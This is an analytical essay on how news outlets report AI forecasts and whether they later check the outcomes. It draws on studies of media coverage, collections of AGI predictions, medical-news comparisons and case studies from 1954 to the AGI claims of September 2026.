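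Pessimism also spread beyond newspapers. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) describes how expectations in the AI world swung towards early AGI at the start of 2025, then to dates even later than before in the second half of the year. The *AI 2027* team lengthened its forecasts in the same period.

### Eighteen months of progress

Benjamin Todd reviewed a range of forecasts on 24 October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. His main results, with the forecasts he compared them to, were these:

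| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd, in 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters, people with the best records on world events: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
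| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

The fourth row was the biggest surprise. The researchers, who had all published at leading conferences, answered the survey in December 2024. On 8 September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which a foundation had offered $1 million each. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. A median of 2054 means that at least half of the researchers would have thought it more likely than not that the problem would still be open in 2050. It doesn't mean that they ruled out 2026, just as a mode of 2027 didn't commit Kokotajlo's team to that year. Todd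 had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and calls his estimate "woefully off".

These results rule out a plateau in mathematics and programming. The METR result alone would be weaker evidence, because it covers software tasks and some people distrust it, but the mathematics results do not depend on it. Sales also kept rising steeply, so no AI winter followed within the next year. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), a spring survey of a large forecasting panel, found that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer.

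Newport may well have been right that simply enlarging the models had become less rewarding, but it didn't follow that AI would stop improving. *AI 2027* had described a company training a model by late 2025 with 200 times the computing power used for GPT-4. When the forecasters graded the story, their best guess was that nobody had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, although they were very unsure. If they were right, much of the progress in 2025 came from other methods, such as training models by trial and error and giving them more time to work on each answer.

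Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone was too cautious makes that article look better. But he also reports his own errors, including a revenue forecast for the leading companies ($225 billion by the end of 2026) that may prove too high. He also finds that the heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months, and Amodei's forecast about code fits that pattern.

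"Almost everyone" is too strong for 2025, because at least one other large group predicted that year quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined this group's predictions for the end of the year. Their median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified they were too optimistic; they expected 88%, but the best model scored 81%. The serious underestimates mostly concern 2026.

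The last row of Todd's table is the sceptics' best evidence. In August 2025 David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". Fourteen months later AI had solved a famous mathematics problem, but it had not visibly changed national output or employment. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, had pointed out to the Financial Times that AI companies were sending their own engineers to help customers install AI systems. He argued that they would not bother if they thought they were close to automating all human work. The result counts against anyone who promised that agents would transform companies in 2025, but not against Todd, who had also expected the economy to carry on much as normal for a while.

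### The sceptics' records

According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy". He was badly wrong, because by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. But Marcus was right to doubt Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and he noticed in 2022 that no radiologist had lost a job to AI. He has done well when doubting forecasts that something very broad would happen soon, and badly when he declared a particular skill out of reach.

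Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter, has made far more extreme claims about AI's failure. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, calls him the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Dan Luu is a programmer who had earlier graded famous futurists and found them mostly wrong, so he was not simply looking for sceptics to embarrass. His examples include these:

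- Zitron called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive. Gemini had 750 million by the end of that year.
- In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.
- He implied that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, would find no buyer even at $10 billion. It sold for $60 billion.
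- In January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

Luu compares Zitron with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has kept predicting extremely fast progress. When a prediction that AI is about to stop improving fails, a sceptic can repeat it with a later date, as Musk does with driverless cars. Zitron eventually wrote that putting dates on his predictions was not very useful, and Luu finds that he did so less often afterwards. Some of Zitron's readers now say that he is early rather than wrong, a defence that optimists also use.

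Luu's sample of Zitron's predictions may not be representative, because he asked ChatGPT for a list and then read the posts it linked to. He is also openly contemptuous, and he expects that his article contains errors. But he made some effort to be fair. He left out a prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, which critics had wrongly counted as a failure. Zitron's larger claim, that the finances of AI companies will eventually give way, has no deadline and could still come true.

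### No return to the plateau stories

None of the publications that ran the plateau stories is known to have revisited them. They have kept covering AI, which puts them at step 2 on the four-step scale of follow-up. The Financial Times changed its original page only to fix Brundage's quotation. Obsolete, Todd and Luu checked the stories, but they publish on their own sites and reach far fewer people than NPR does.

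Kokotajlo and his co-authors did more than these newsrooms. They put a dated note in the introduction to their scenario, graded it twice in 2026, and announced changes that weakened their case as well as those that strengthened it. This was easier because they had published numbers, whereas an editor revisiting "Is AI hitting a wall?" would first have had to define "a wall".

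## What studies of news coverage and of past forecasts have measured

Famous forecasts can't show how newspapers usually treat a forecast, because they are the ones historians and critics kept citing. Forecasts that were printed once and forgotten don't appear in histories of AI. Measuring the usual treatment requires a content analysis, in which human or automated coders classify a defined set of articles by fixed rules. No published study is known to have taken a set of AI forecasts and counted how many the press later checked. Researchers have measured the tone of AI news and the sources reporters quote, and others have collected old forecasts and compared their dates. The closest counts of follow-up coverage come from studies of medical news.

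### One year in three American newspapers

Vicsek and colleagues define hype as rising attention combined with inflated language. They studied articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022, keeping only the 208 that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded these on 40 variables and agreed closely on a test subset.

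Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. Most articles contained neither hype nor what Vicsek and colleagues call disappointment rhetoric, meaning statements that AI has fallen short of earlier expectations. Disappointment rhetoric was more common than hype. It sometimes ran through a whole article or appeared in the headline, whereas hype usually took up a sentence or two connected with someone developing the product. The complaint that the press hypes AI doesn't fit these newspapers in that year.

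Disappointment rhetoric is close to a measure of follow-up, because a writer who says that AI has fallen short has to recall what people expected. One of the articles, Steve Lohr's "What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?", reported that "the grand visions of the past are gone" for the company's question-answering system. Four years later, Lohr went to the Mayo Clinic to check Hinton's forecast about radiologists. But an article could also count as disappointment rhetoric if it said only that expectations had been too high, without saying whose they were or what date anyone had given. The coding therefore can't be used to count the articles that reached step 3 on the four-step scale of follow-up, a retrospective that names the forecast.

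The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" were also almost absent from the sample, and writers who used them tended to be criticising unrealistic visions. Ninety per cent of the articles were mainly about the present, and only five were entirely about the future. Mass unemployment came up in five articles. This is evidence that the three papers rarely discussed AGI that year, but there is little evidence here of how they handled forecasts of AGI when they did print them.

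The sample ends five months before the release of ChatGPT, during a dip in coverage. In a headline on 29 June 2022, the day before the cut-off, the Journal said that hype about AI "doesn't always match reality". The sceptical articles could have been right about the promises of the 2010s and still left readers unprepared for what came next. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that articles about AI's current limits may give readers the impression that AI will change only gradually, even if the articles contain no forecast.

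Two of the coding rules limit what the results can show about forecasts. The coders did not distinguish possible benefits from certain ones, so "this program finds tumours" and "this program may find tumours by 2030" both counted as benefits. They also counted only positive expectations as hype, so a prediction that AI would wipe out humanity in 2027 would not have qualified, however excited its language. Vicsek and colleagues say this mattered little in their sample, which had few such predictions, but recommend that later studies include "doomsday hype".

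### Who the reporter quotes

The clearest pattern in the data concerns invested sources, who here include university researchers talking about a system they built.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested sources only | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested source, or no source at all | 41 | 12% | 71% |

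Articles that cited only invested sources were also almost four times as likely as articles that cited only outsiders to say the future would be better than the present. This finding is the best statistical support for the common advice to treat a founder's forecast with care and ask someone else about it.

The subject of a story influences both its tone and its sources. A reporter covering a product launch naturally quotes the company, while one investigating a wrongful arrest quotes lawyers and activists. The study can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show that quoting a critic would have made the coverage less positive. Reporters can also supply criticism themselves, as Vicsek and colleagues found they had in the 21% of single-sided articles that still emphasised costs. This was much more common in the Times, where 38% of the articles with only invested sources stressed costs, than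 in the Journal, where 7% did. Those percentages come from only 52 articles divided among three newspapers, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

### Coverage led by industry

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen published in December 2018, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. It found that most articles followed industry's lead and that journalists often amplified companies' self-interested claims. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Twelve per cent mentioned Elon Musk.

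A third of the sources came from industry, as Nielsen later explained. The institute's press release also said, incorrectly, that a third of the articles relied on industry sources. If ten articles each quote one executive and two professors, a third of the sources come from industry, but every article quotes an industry source.

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2022), in *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, argue that British journalists, through the sources they chose and the comparisons they made, built up an expectation of "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of separate technologies that together can solve nearly any problem. A reader who sees AI credited with diagnosing cancer in one article and managing wind farms in another may come to think of it as one very capable machine, even though a search of the archives for "AGI" would find neither article.

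In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen draws on this work and on a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". He also cites a Canadian study that found very few critics in established news media. CAIS, a German centre for internet research, reached a similar conclusion in its overview of the literature.

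Nielsen quotes the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, who complained that news organisations hype AI during its boom years "without even looking into their archives", and he judges her largely right. The research he describes supports her point about hype, since it shows industry setting the agenda and reporters taking claims at face value. But these studies measured sources, topics and tone, and he does not describe any of them as counting how often reporters looked up old stories. Gebru's remark about archives therefore remains an impression, like Gary Marcus's about coverage of Musk.

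### After ChatGPT

João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared AI coverage in The New York Times, *de Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes ChatGPT's first ten months. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a press release about their article, reports that they found fascination with ChatGPT but also much tension and uncertainty. Coverage in all three newspapers showed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over what AI should become, and writers compared AI to nuclear weapons. Magalhães and Smit conclude that "hype" is too simple a description of the coverage.

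They identify a recurring idea that they call "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that AI will certainly change everything but nobody knows how. Magalhães thinks this idea served the interests of large technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist AI. A forecast such as "AI will transform society" can't be proved wrong, because it has no date and no criterion for deciding whether it came true. A newspaper could therefore stop printing extravagant claims and still regularly publish predictions that nobody can test.

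*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the largest and most recent of these studies. It covers 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, it also includes 4,000 articles, a thousand per region, that turned up in the same search but were about something else, such as stories about Air India that matched the search term "AI".

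Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to summarize each article's moral in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. They classed an article as cautionary if any keyword was on a list that included "risk", "privacy" and "accountability". North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than those from elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when they adjusted for whether an article was positive, neutral or negative.

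The adjustment for negativity can't show by itself that two thirds of the extra caution is just the usual negativity of North American news, because it also removes real concern about AI. For example, if a reporter finds that a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, that finding makes the article negative and also makes its moral cautionary.

The comparison articles are more useful, since they show how the same newspapers wrote about other subjects:

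| Estimated share of negative articles | About AI | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American papers were more negative than the others about both AI and other news, but they were less negative about AI than about other news. That fits the explanation Piper and Pearman prefer, a general habit of negative reporting. However, the comparison is flawed because their published instructions asked the models how each story portrayed AI, which makes little sense for an article on another subject.

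The study's list of cautionary keywords is also broad. It includes "trust", "security" and "responsibility", so a positive article about a bank's secure new chatbot might count as cautionary. Human readers found 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant to the articles, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly to moderately. *China Daily*, one of the two sources for China, is state-owned, so the regional differences partly reflect who owns the newspapers.

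None of these studies includes an article from after September 2024, so they can't be used to judge whether the plateau stories of August 2025 or the reports of AGI in September 2026 were typical of their time. Research on public opinion has also neglected the subject. For *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and were surprised to find AGI almost absent from them.

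### Why the findings differ

Brennen and Nielsen found the press uncritical, Vicsek and colleagues found it disillusioned, and Piper and Pearman found it cautious. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) point out in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* that the methods of such studies are often hard to compare. They also note that six of the most comprehensive studies drew their data mainly from The New York Times, and that studies with larger samples usually span decades, so old articles influence their conclusions about today's press.

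Both descriptions can be accurate, because the mood changed between the periods they cover. The British articles came from the boom of the late 2010s, when coverage was rising towards its 2019 peak, and the 208 American articles came from the slump that followed.

The choice of newspapers matters about as much. In the American sample, 58% of the Journal's articles were mainly positive and 27% mainly negative, compared with 29% and 50% of the Post's. The Journal also supplied nearly half of the sample. If each of the three papers had counted equally, positive articles would have led negative ones by about 42% to 40% instead of 46% to 37%. Without the Journal, mainly negative articles would have outnumbered mainly positive ones.

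Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies define their categories. A hypothetical article might report that a company has announced software to help radiologists read scans faster, add that two hospitals are not convinced, and end with a warning about patients' privacy. Brennen and Nielsen would classify it as prompted by industry. Vicsek and colleagues would find both benefits and drawbacks in it, but no hype, because nobody promised a revolution. Piper and Pearman would probably class it as cautionary because of its ending. All three classifications are reasonable, but none records whether the software arrived on time.

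### What collections of old forecasts show

Other researchers have collected the forecasts themselves. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI that had been made by 2018. It also lists 19 surveys on the subject, the first published in 1972.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when AI with human-like abilities would arrive, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single date. They then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The data did not support the first, that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die. The second, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, had more support,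 since that was the most common range.

The most common range still did not contain most of the predictions. Armstrong later published a breakdown in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, a post by a project that studies AI forecasts. It used a wider range of 10 to 25 years:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
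|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside even the wider range. The saying that AI is always twenty years away describes the predictions of AGI researchers and futurists fairly well, but those of other AI researchers poorly.

#### The error about experts

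Because of a spreadsheet error, Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. If correct, this result would have weakened the case for newspapers quoting scientists on the date of AGI. AI Impacts explained that the data had a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, but none for whether the person was an expert. "Expert authority" was one of the possible entries in that column, alongside others such as models and philosophical arguments. Armstrong and Sotala had treated the 62 predictions labelled "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'.

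Five people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. One of the 62 supposed experts was Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote Life magazine's article about Shakey. Both authors accepted the correction. A copy of the paper still in circulation gives the original finding in its abstract and does not mention the correction.

The table of four groups is the better comparison, and it shows clear differences. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts the typical AGI researcher's predicted date about two decades earlier than that of the typical AI researcher outside the field. This difference doesn't show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may know more about how close AGI is, or people who already believe it is close may be the ones who choose to work on it. AI Impacts expects some bias from this self-selection but can't say how much.

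#### Who gets into the collection

Career choice is the first of several things that affect whose predictions reach the news. Someone who expects AGI in ten years has a reason to say so publicly, while someone who expects it in a hundred may never raise the subject. Reporters then choose whom to cover. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a study of three decades of American and British news in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space.

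A survey avoids some of this by asking everyone the same question. In the early 1970s Donald Michie polled computer scientists about human-level AI, and most of them thought it would not arrive before about 2014. At around the same time, Life attributed to Minsky a forecast of three to eight years, which was much less accurate and decades shorter than most of the respondents expected.

Surviving printed predictions from that period lean the other way. The collection has six made before 1980, and AI Impacts (2015) found that all six gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be one in 64. So the earliest forecasters in the collection were probably more optimistic than later ones. Otherwise, predictions from before and after 2000 give similar waits, but most of the collection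 dates from within twenty years of 2000, so a large change would have been surprising.

#### Counting failures too early

It is too early to use a collection such as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* to work out how often forecasts of AGI fail. The median date by which people in the dataset thought human-level AI more likely than not is 2037, so at least half of the predictions are still open.

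The failure rate among the rest is also bound to be misleading, because until AGI exists, every forecast whose date has passed is a failure. Suppose ten people made forecasts in 2000 and chose dates five years apart, from 2005 to 2050, and suppose that AGI arrives in 2031 by a definition they all accept. At the end of 2026, five forecasts will have failed and none will have succeeded, exactly as if AGI were never going to arrive. The best forecast, for 2030, will still be open. A list of failed forecasts will therefore contain only those with early dates. It is good evidence against the people who made them, especially those who appear several times, but weak evidence about forecasts with later dates.

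Expected dates for AGI have also moved too much since 2012 for the joke that it is always the same number of years away to hold. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey in which the answers of 289 machine learning researchers implied an even chance of human-level AI by 2060, then 41 years away. Survey estimates had been moving later since 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the reverse over the past five years, with expert forecasts shifting from the middle of the century towards the near term. In one survey of researchers, the estimate for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Benjamin Todd's review showed that some surveyed researchers had been too cautious in their forecasts for mathematics.

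### How newspapers follow up medical findings

Researchers have counted how often newspapers tell readers that something they reported about medicine turned out to be wrong, but there is no such count for AI. François Gonon, a neuroscientist at the University of Bordeaux, worked on two of the medical studies.

In the first, *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to Be False* (2012), Gonon, Konsman and colleagues examined research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They searched a scientific database and the newspaper archive Factiva, and found 47 papers from the 1990s that newspapers had reported soon after publication. They then gathered research up to 2011 related to the ten most covered papers to see how the findings had held up.

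Seven of the ten papers were the first to report their finding. Later research refuted or greatly weakened six of these findings, and the seventh, which nobody had properly retested, looked unlikely to be true. Of the other three papers, two held up and one was weakened. Newspapers published 223 articles about the ten papers, or about 22 each, but only 57 about the 67 related studies, less than one each. Only one of those 57 articles mentioned that a finding from the ten papers had been weakened.

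The first study examined only ten papers on one disorder, and the researchers had picked the ones that newspapers covered most. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (2017), by Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, addressed both problems. The researchers began with a database of 4,723 studies that had linked a risk factor to a disease, in psychiatry, neurology and four other areas of medicine such as cancer. They then searched Factiva for newspaper coverage of each study and compared the study's result with a meta-analysis, which pools all the available studies of the same question.

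Newspapers covered 156 of the studies, and meta-analyses confirmed 76 of them (49%). For risk factors that readers cannot change, such as genes, newspapers covered 13.1% of the first studies but only 1.2% of later ones. For habits such as smoking, the difference was small (12.8% against 9.7%), perhaps because readers can act on such news whenever it appears. Newspapers covered none of the first studies that found no effect.

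The researchers found that newspapers had published 234 articles about 35 initial studies whose findings the meta-analyses did not confirm. Only four articles covered a later study that found no effect and mentioned that it contradicted the original claim.

If newspapers treat AI forecasts similarly, the common complaint that they don't report failed predictions is right. But the comparison has limits, which could make the complaint look either more or less justified than it is.

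- A medical finding has no deadline. The refutation arrives without warning, often as several studies over many years, so no editor can put it in the diary. A dated forecast is easier to check, as Futurism showed when it reviewed Amodei's prediction about code at exactly six months.
- Medical refutations do at least appear in print, though often in less prominent journals. In the ADHD study, journals whose papers made the news had an average impact factor (a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal) of 17.1, compared with 6.4 for those whose related papers did not. When a forecast of AGI fails, there may be no paper, no press release and nobody whose job it is to announce the result.
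- Few people have a personal interest in whether a gene really raises the risk of a disease. Musk has investors, rivals and a large number of critics, and car sites publish lists of his missed dates. A forecast by an obscure professor is probably more like the gene.
- A meta-analysis gives a verdict that most scientists will accept. No comparable authority can rule on whether AGI has arrived, which gives a cautious editor a good reason to wait.

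The medical studies also provide no evidence about forecasts that come true late, because a failed finding about a gene rarely turns out to be true ten years later. But their second design would work for AI. A researcher could take a large set of dated forecasts, such as the 1,300 predictions counted by 2018, search newspaper archives for the original reports, and then look for later articles that name the forecast and give its outcome. The researcher would have to include forecasts that AI would stall as well as forecasts of rapid progress, and search for successes as carefully as for failures.

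## What the cases share, where they differ and why outcomes go unreported

The nine forecasts turned out differently enough to suggest what makes a follow-up likely, but nine famous cases can't show how often the press follows up. The step in the table below is the highest that any known report reached on the four-step scale: silence (1), a later story that doesn't mention the forecast (2), a retrospective that names it (3) or an update on the original page (4).

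| Who predicted what, and by when | How the press reported it | By the deadline | Who reported the outcome | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: machine translation in important fields by 1957 to 1959 | Widely, often from IBM's press release | No usable system | A government committee; the press reached step 2 | Free online translation, decades later |
| US Navy, 1958: a perceptron that reads and writes in about a year | As a future conscious machine | Ready a year late, and unable to write | No known comparison in the press (step 1 or 2) | Neural networks do both |
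| Minsky, according to Life, 1970: average human intelligence by 1973 to 1978 | With other researchers' doubts about the date | Nothing close | No known news report (step 1) | Language models do some of the tasks |
| Fifth Generation, 1981: in press accounts, computers that talk and translate by the 1990s | As a race with Japan | Parallel computers that did neither | The New York Times and others (step 3) | Fluent versions of both came decades later |
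| Hinton, 2016: AI beats radiologists by 2021, perhaps 2026 | Increasingly as the end of the job | Better in one laboratory test, but hospitals still needed radiologists | The New York Times and others (step 3) | AI helps radiologists find more cancers |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 | As his promise, sometimes with doubts | None | Car sites and magazine features (step 3) | About 1,300 in December 2026 |
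| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code by September | Often without the programmers' continuing role | Met or nearly met at Anthropic, missed across the industry | Futurism (step 3) | 75% of Google's new code by April 2026 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025: superhuman AI, most likely in 2027 | As a prediction, then as a delayed one | Not yet due | The forecasters, on their own page (step 4) | They expect 2027 again |
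| Several publications, August 2025: slow progress from now on | As a question or as experts' opinion | No deadline, but rapid progress within a year | Newsletters; the original outlets reached step 2 | AI solved a famous mathematics problem |

In most of these cases, some reports or headlines made the forecast sound bolder than it was. Several forecasts also came partly true long after their dates. Fluent machine translation and conversation arrived decades after the projects of 1954 and 1981 had promised them. They came from neural networks, while those projects had relied on hand-written rules, so few reporters had reason to connect them with the earlier promises.

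### What the followed-up forecasts had

Reporters named the old forecast and gave its outcome in four cases: Japan's Fifth Generation project and the forecasts by Hinton, Musk and Amodei. Public funding doesn't explain why they followed up on these four. The Fifth Generation was publicly funded, but so were the perceptron and, from 1956, Dostert's research, and no known news story compared the results of either with what was promised.

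A measurable claim did not guarantee a follow-up either. Life listed things that Minsky's machine would do, but nobody checked whether it had been built. Hinton never specified what AI would do better than radiologists, but Steve Lohr of The New York Times still visited a hospital to check.

It seems to help more if the forecaster stays in the news. Musk, Hinton and Amodei all remained prominent, so reporters still had reasons to write about them. But Minsky was still a leading figure in 1978. Part of the difference may be that reporters can now find an old quotation in seconds with a search engine, whereas in the 1970s they needed a library of clippings. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of prominence from that of easier searching.

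The Fifth Generation project's fixed end date helped get its outcome reported mainly because the organisers held a conference on that date. No event marked Amodei's deadline, but it came only six months after his prediction, when people still remembered the headlines.

### Six explanations for the silence

A missed deadline usually gives reporters no event to cover. There were no Tesla robotaxis on 31 December 2020, and companies don't announce that something has failed to happen. The forecast in Life expired in the same way. But Futurism published a story when Amodei's six months ran out, so an editor who has noted the date can treat the deadline itself as news.

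Vague terms make outcomes harder to judge. Anyone revisiting the plateau stories would first have to decide what counts as a plateau. Kaiser, in *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, blames journalists for some of the vagueness. Between 2020 and 2023, American reporters typically wrote just "AI" for both existing chatbots and AGI, which did not exist. A reader who sees chatbots improve may then think that a forecast of AGI is coming true. Reporters could still judge the Fifth Generation, however. Its promise of "computers that think" was as vague as any in the table, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the new machine didn't talk.

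When forecasters move a date, they give reporters a newer story to write. Georgetown's machine translation project did this in 1967, and Musk has been doing it for eleven years. Musk's old dates eventually attracted attention because a long run of them makes an entertaining list. Nobody set a new date for the forecast in Life, but the press also ignored the passing of its original deadline.

Reporters may also avoid embarrassing people whose interviews they need. This is difficult to test because unasked questions leave no record. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) cites a study of Chinese journalists who worried about their editorial independence and sought approval before reporting critically on potential AI partners. Some American publishers also have financial ties to AI companies. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), the technology critic Max Read said that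 New York magazine's owner, which had licensed its articles to OpenAI, refused to exclude one he had written. Among the cases, Marcus's complaint about soft interviews with executives fits this explanation best. Two others count against it, since Hinton discussed his own mistake with Lohr, and Futurism did not need access to Amodei to see that six months had passed.

Outcomes can go unreported because staff leave or publications close. Life stopped publishing weekly before its forecast could be proved wrong, and a publication can go through several editors before an eight-year deadline passes. Neither reason excuses the Financial Times, which told readers in 1954 to expect a translating machine by 1958 and is not known to have told them what happened.

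Finally, a new forecast is more newsworthy than an old one that failed. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, said that "what is missing is follow-up reporting" and that the system rewards what is new. Porto was discussing AI products, but the same pressure applies to forecasts. In WNYC Studios' *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, Sam Harnett, who covered technology for a San Francisco radio station in 2015, said that he had to file quick stories and was soon using the industry's misleading words. The 1967 story in *Science* fits this pattern because it printed Georgetown's new forecast and left out the old one. Lohr's article is an exception, since it treated a forecast almost nine years old as news.

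Freshness is still the best of the six explanations because it also accounts for most of the exceptions. Reporters revisit old forecasts when something new has happened. The Fifth Generation had its closing conference, Musk kept making new promises, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize the same month The New Republic returned to his forecast. Lohr could report that Hinton now admitted a mistake. If this explanation is right, forecasts that come true late should also go unnoticed, since no event marks the day they come true. That is roughly what happened when Google reached 75% AI-written code.

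### The claim of AGI in September 2026

Journalists had warning that a company would claim to have built AGI. In the New York Times column *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose (2025) expected such a claim "probably in 2026 or 2027", followed by arguments over whether it was "real" AGI. *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI*, a Nieman Lab forecast, described an executive announcing AGI at a product launch and offering test results as proof to a press unready to question them. The writer advised reporters to examine who had designed each test, and warned that a high score shows only that a system is good at that test.

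OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang was blunter, but neither man gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI. OpenAI made no formal declaration, so a strict judge might not count Roose's forecast as correct, but it was close to what happened, including the arguments he predicted.

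The first reports mostly attributed the claim, with little further scrutiny. The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) attributed the phrase "AGI Era" to the company. Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, in India's Free Press Journal, began with Huang's words but mentioned that researchers disagreed. 720 The Voice's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026), a brief on a Georgia radio station's site that its publisher tagged as AI-assisted, noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the claim, but its summary called the news "a significant milestone in AI technology" without attribution.

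Closer scrutiny took longer. A week after the release, the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. It also pointed out that a different, more capable model had produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so the solution was not evidence of what Astra could do. A week later, Musser quoted the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* followed on 8 October and reported independent researchers' doubts about how OpenAI had obtained its scores.

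Nieman Lab's warning was therefore about right for the first few days but too pessimistic about the following month. Still, the careful articles may not have reached the people who had seen the quick ones. Live Science restricted its article to members, while anyone could read the radio station's brief.

### Whether to take AGI talk seriously

Journalists disagree about how to cover such claims. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in his technology newsletter Platformer in December 2024, Casey Newton argued that many critics comfort themselves with the belief that AI "is fake and sucks". He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and to trick questions that Gary Marcus had once used to embarrass OpenAI's models, all of which GPT-4 answered correctly. Marcus replied that companies often train new models on the exact examples critics publish, and that the models still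 miss slight variations.

Events over the next two years supported Newton on the main point. Marcus had said that generative AI "could come to a fairly swift end", at least at the valuations of the time. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion. Newton's argument from investment is weaker. He wrote that technology companies and their backers are usually right, and he took their planned spending as a sign that they had seen something real. But large companies also bought expert systems in the 1980s, shortly before that boom collapsed.

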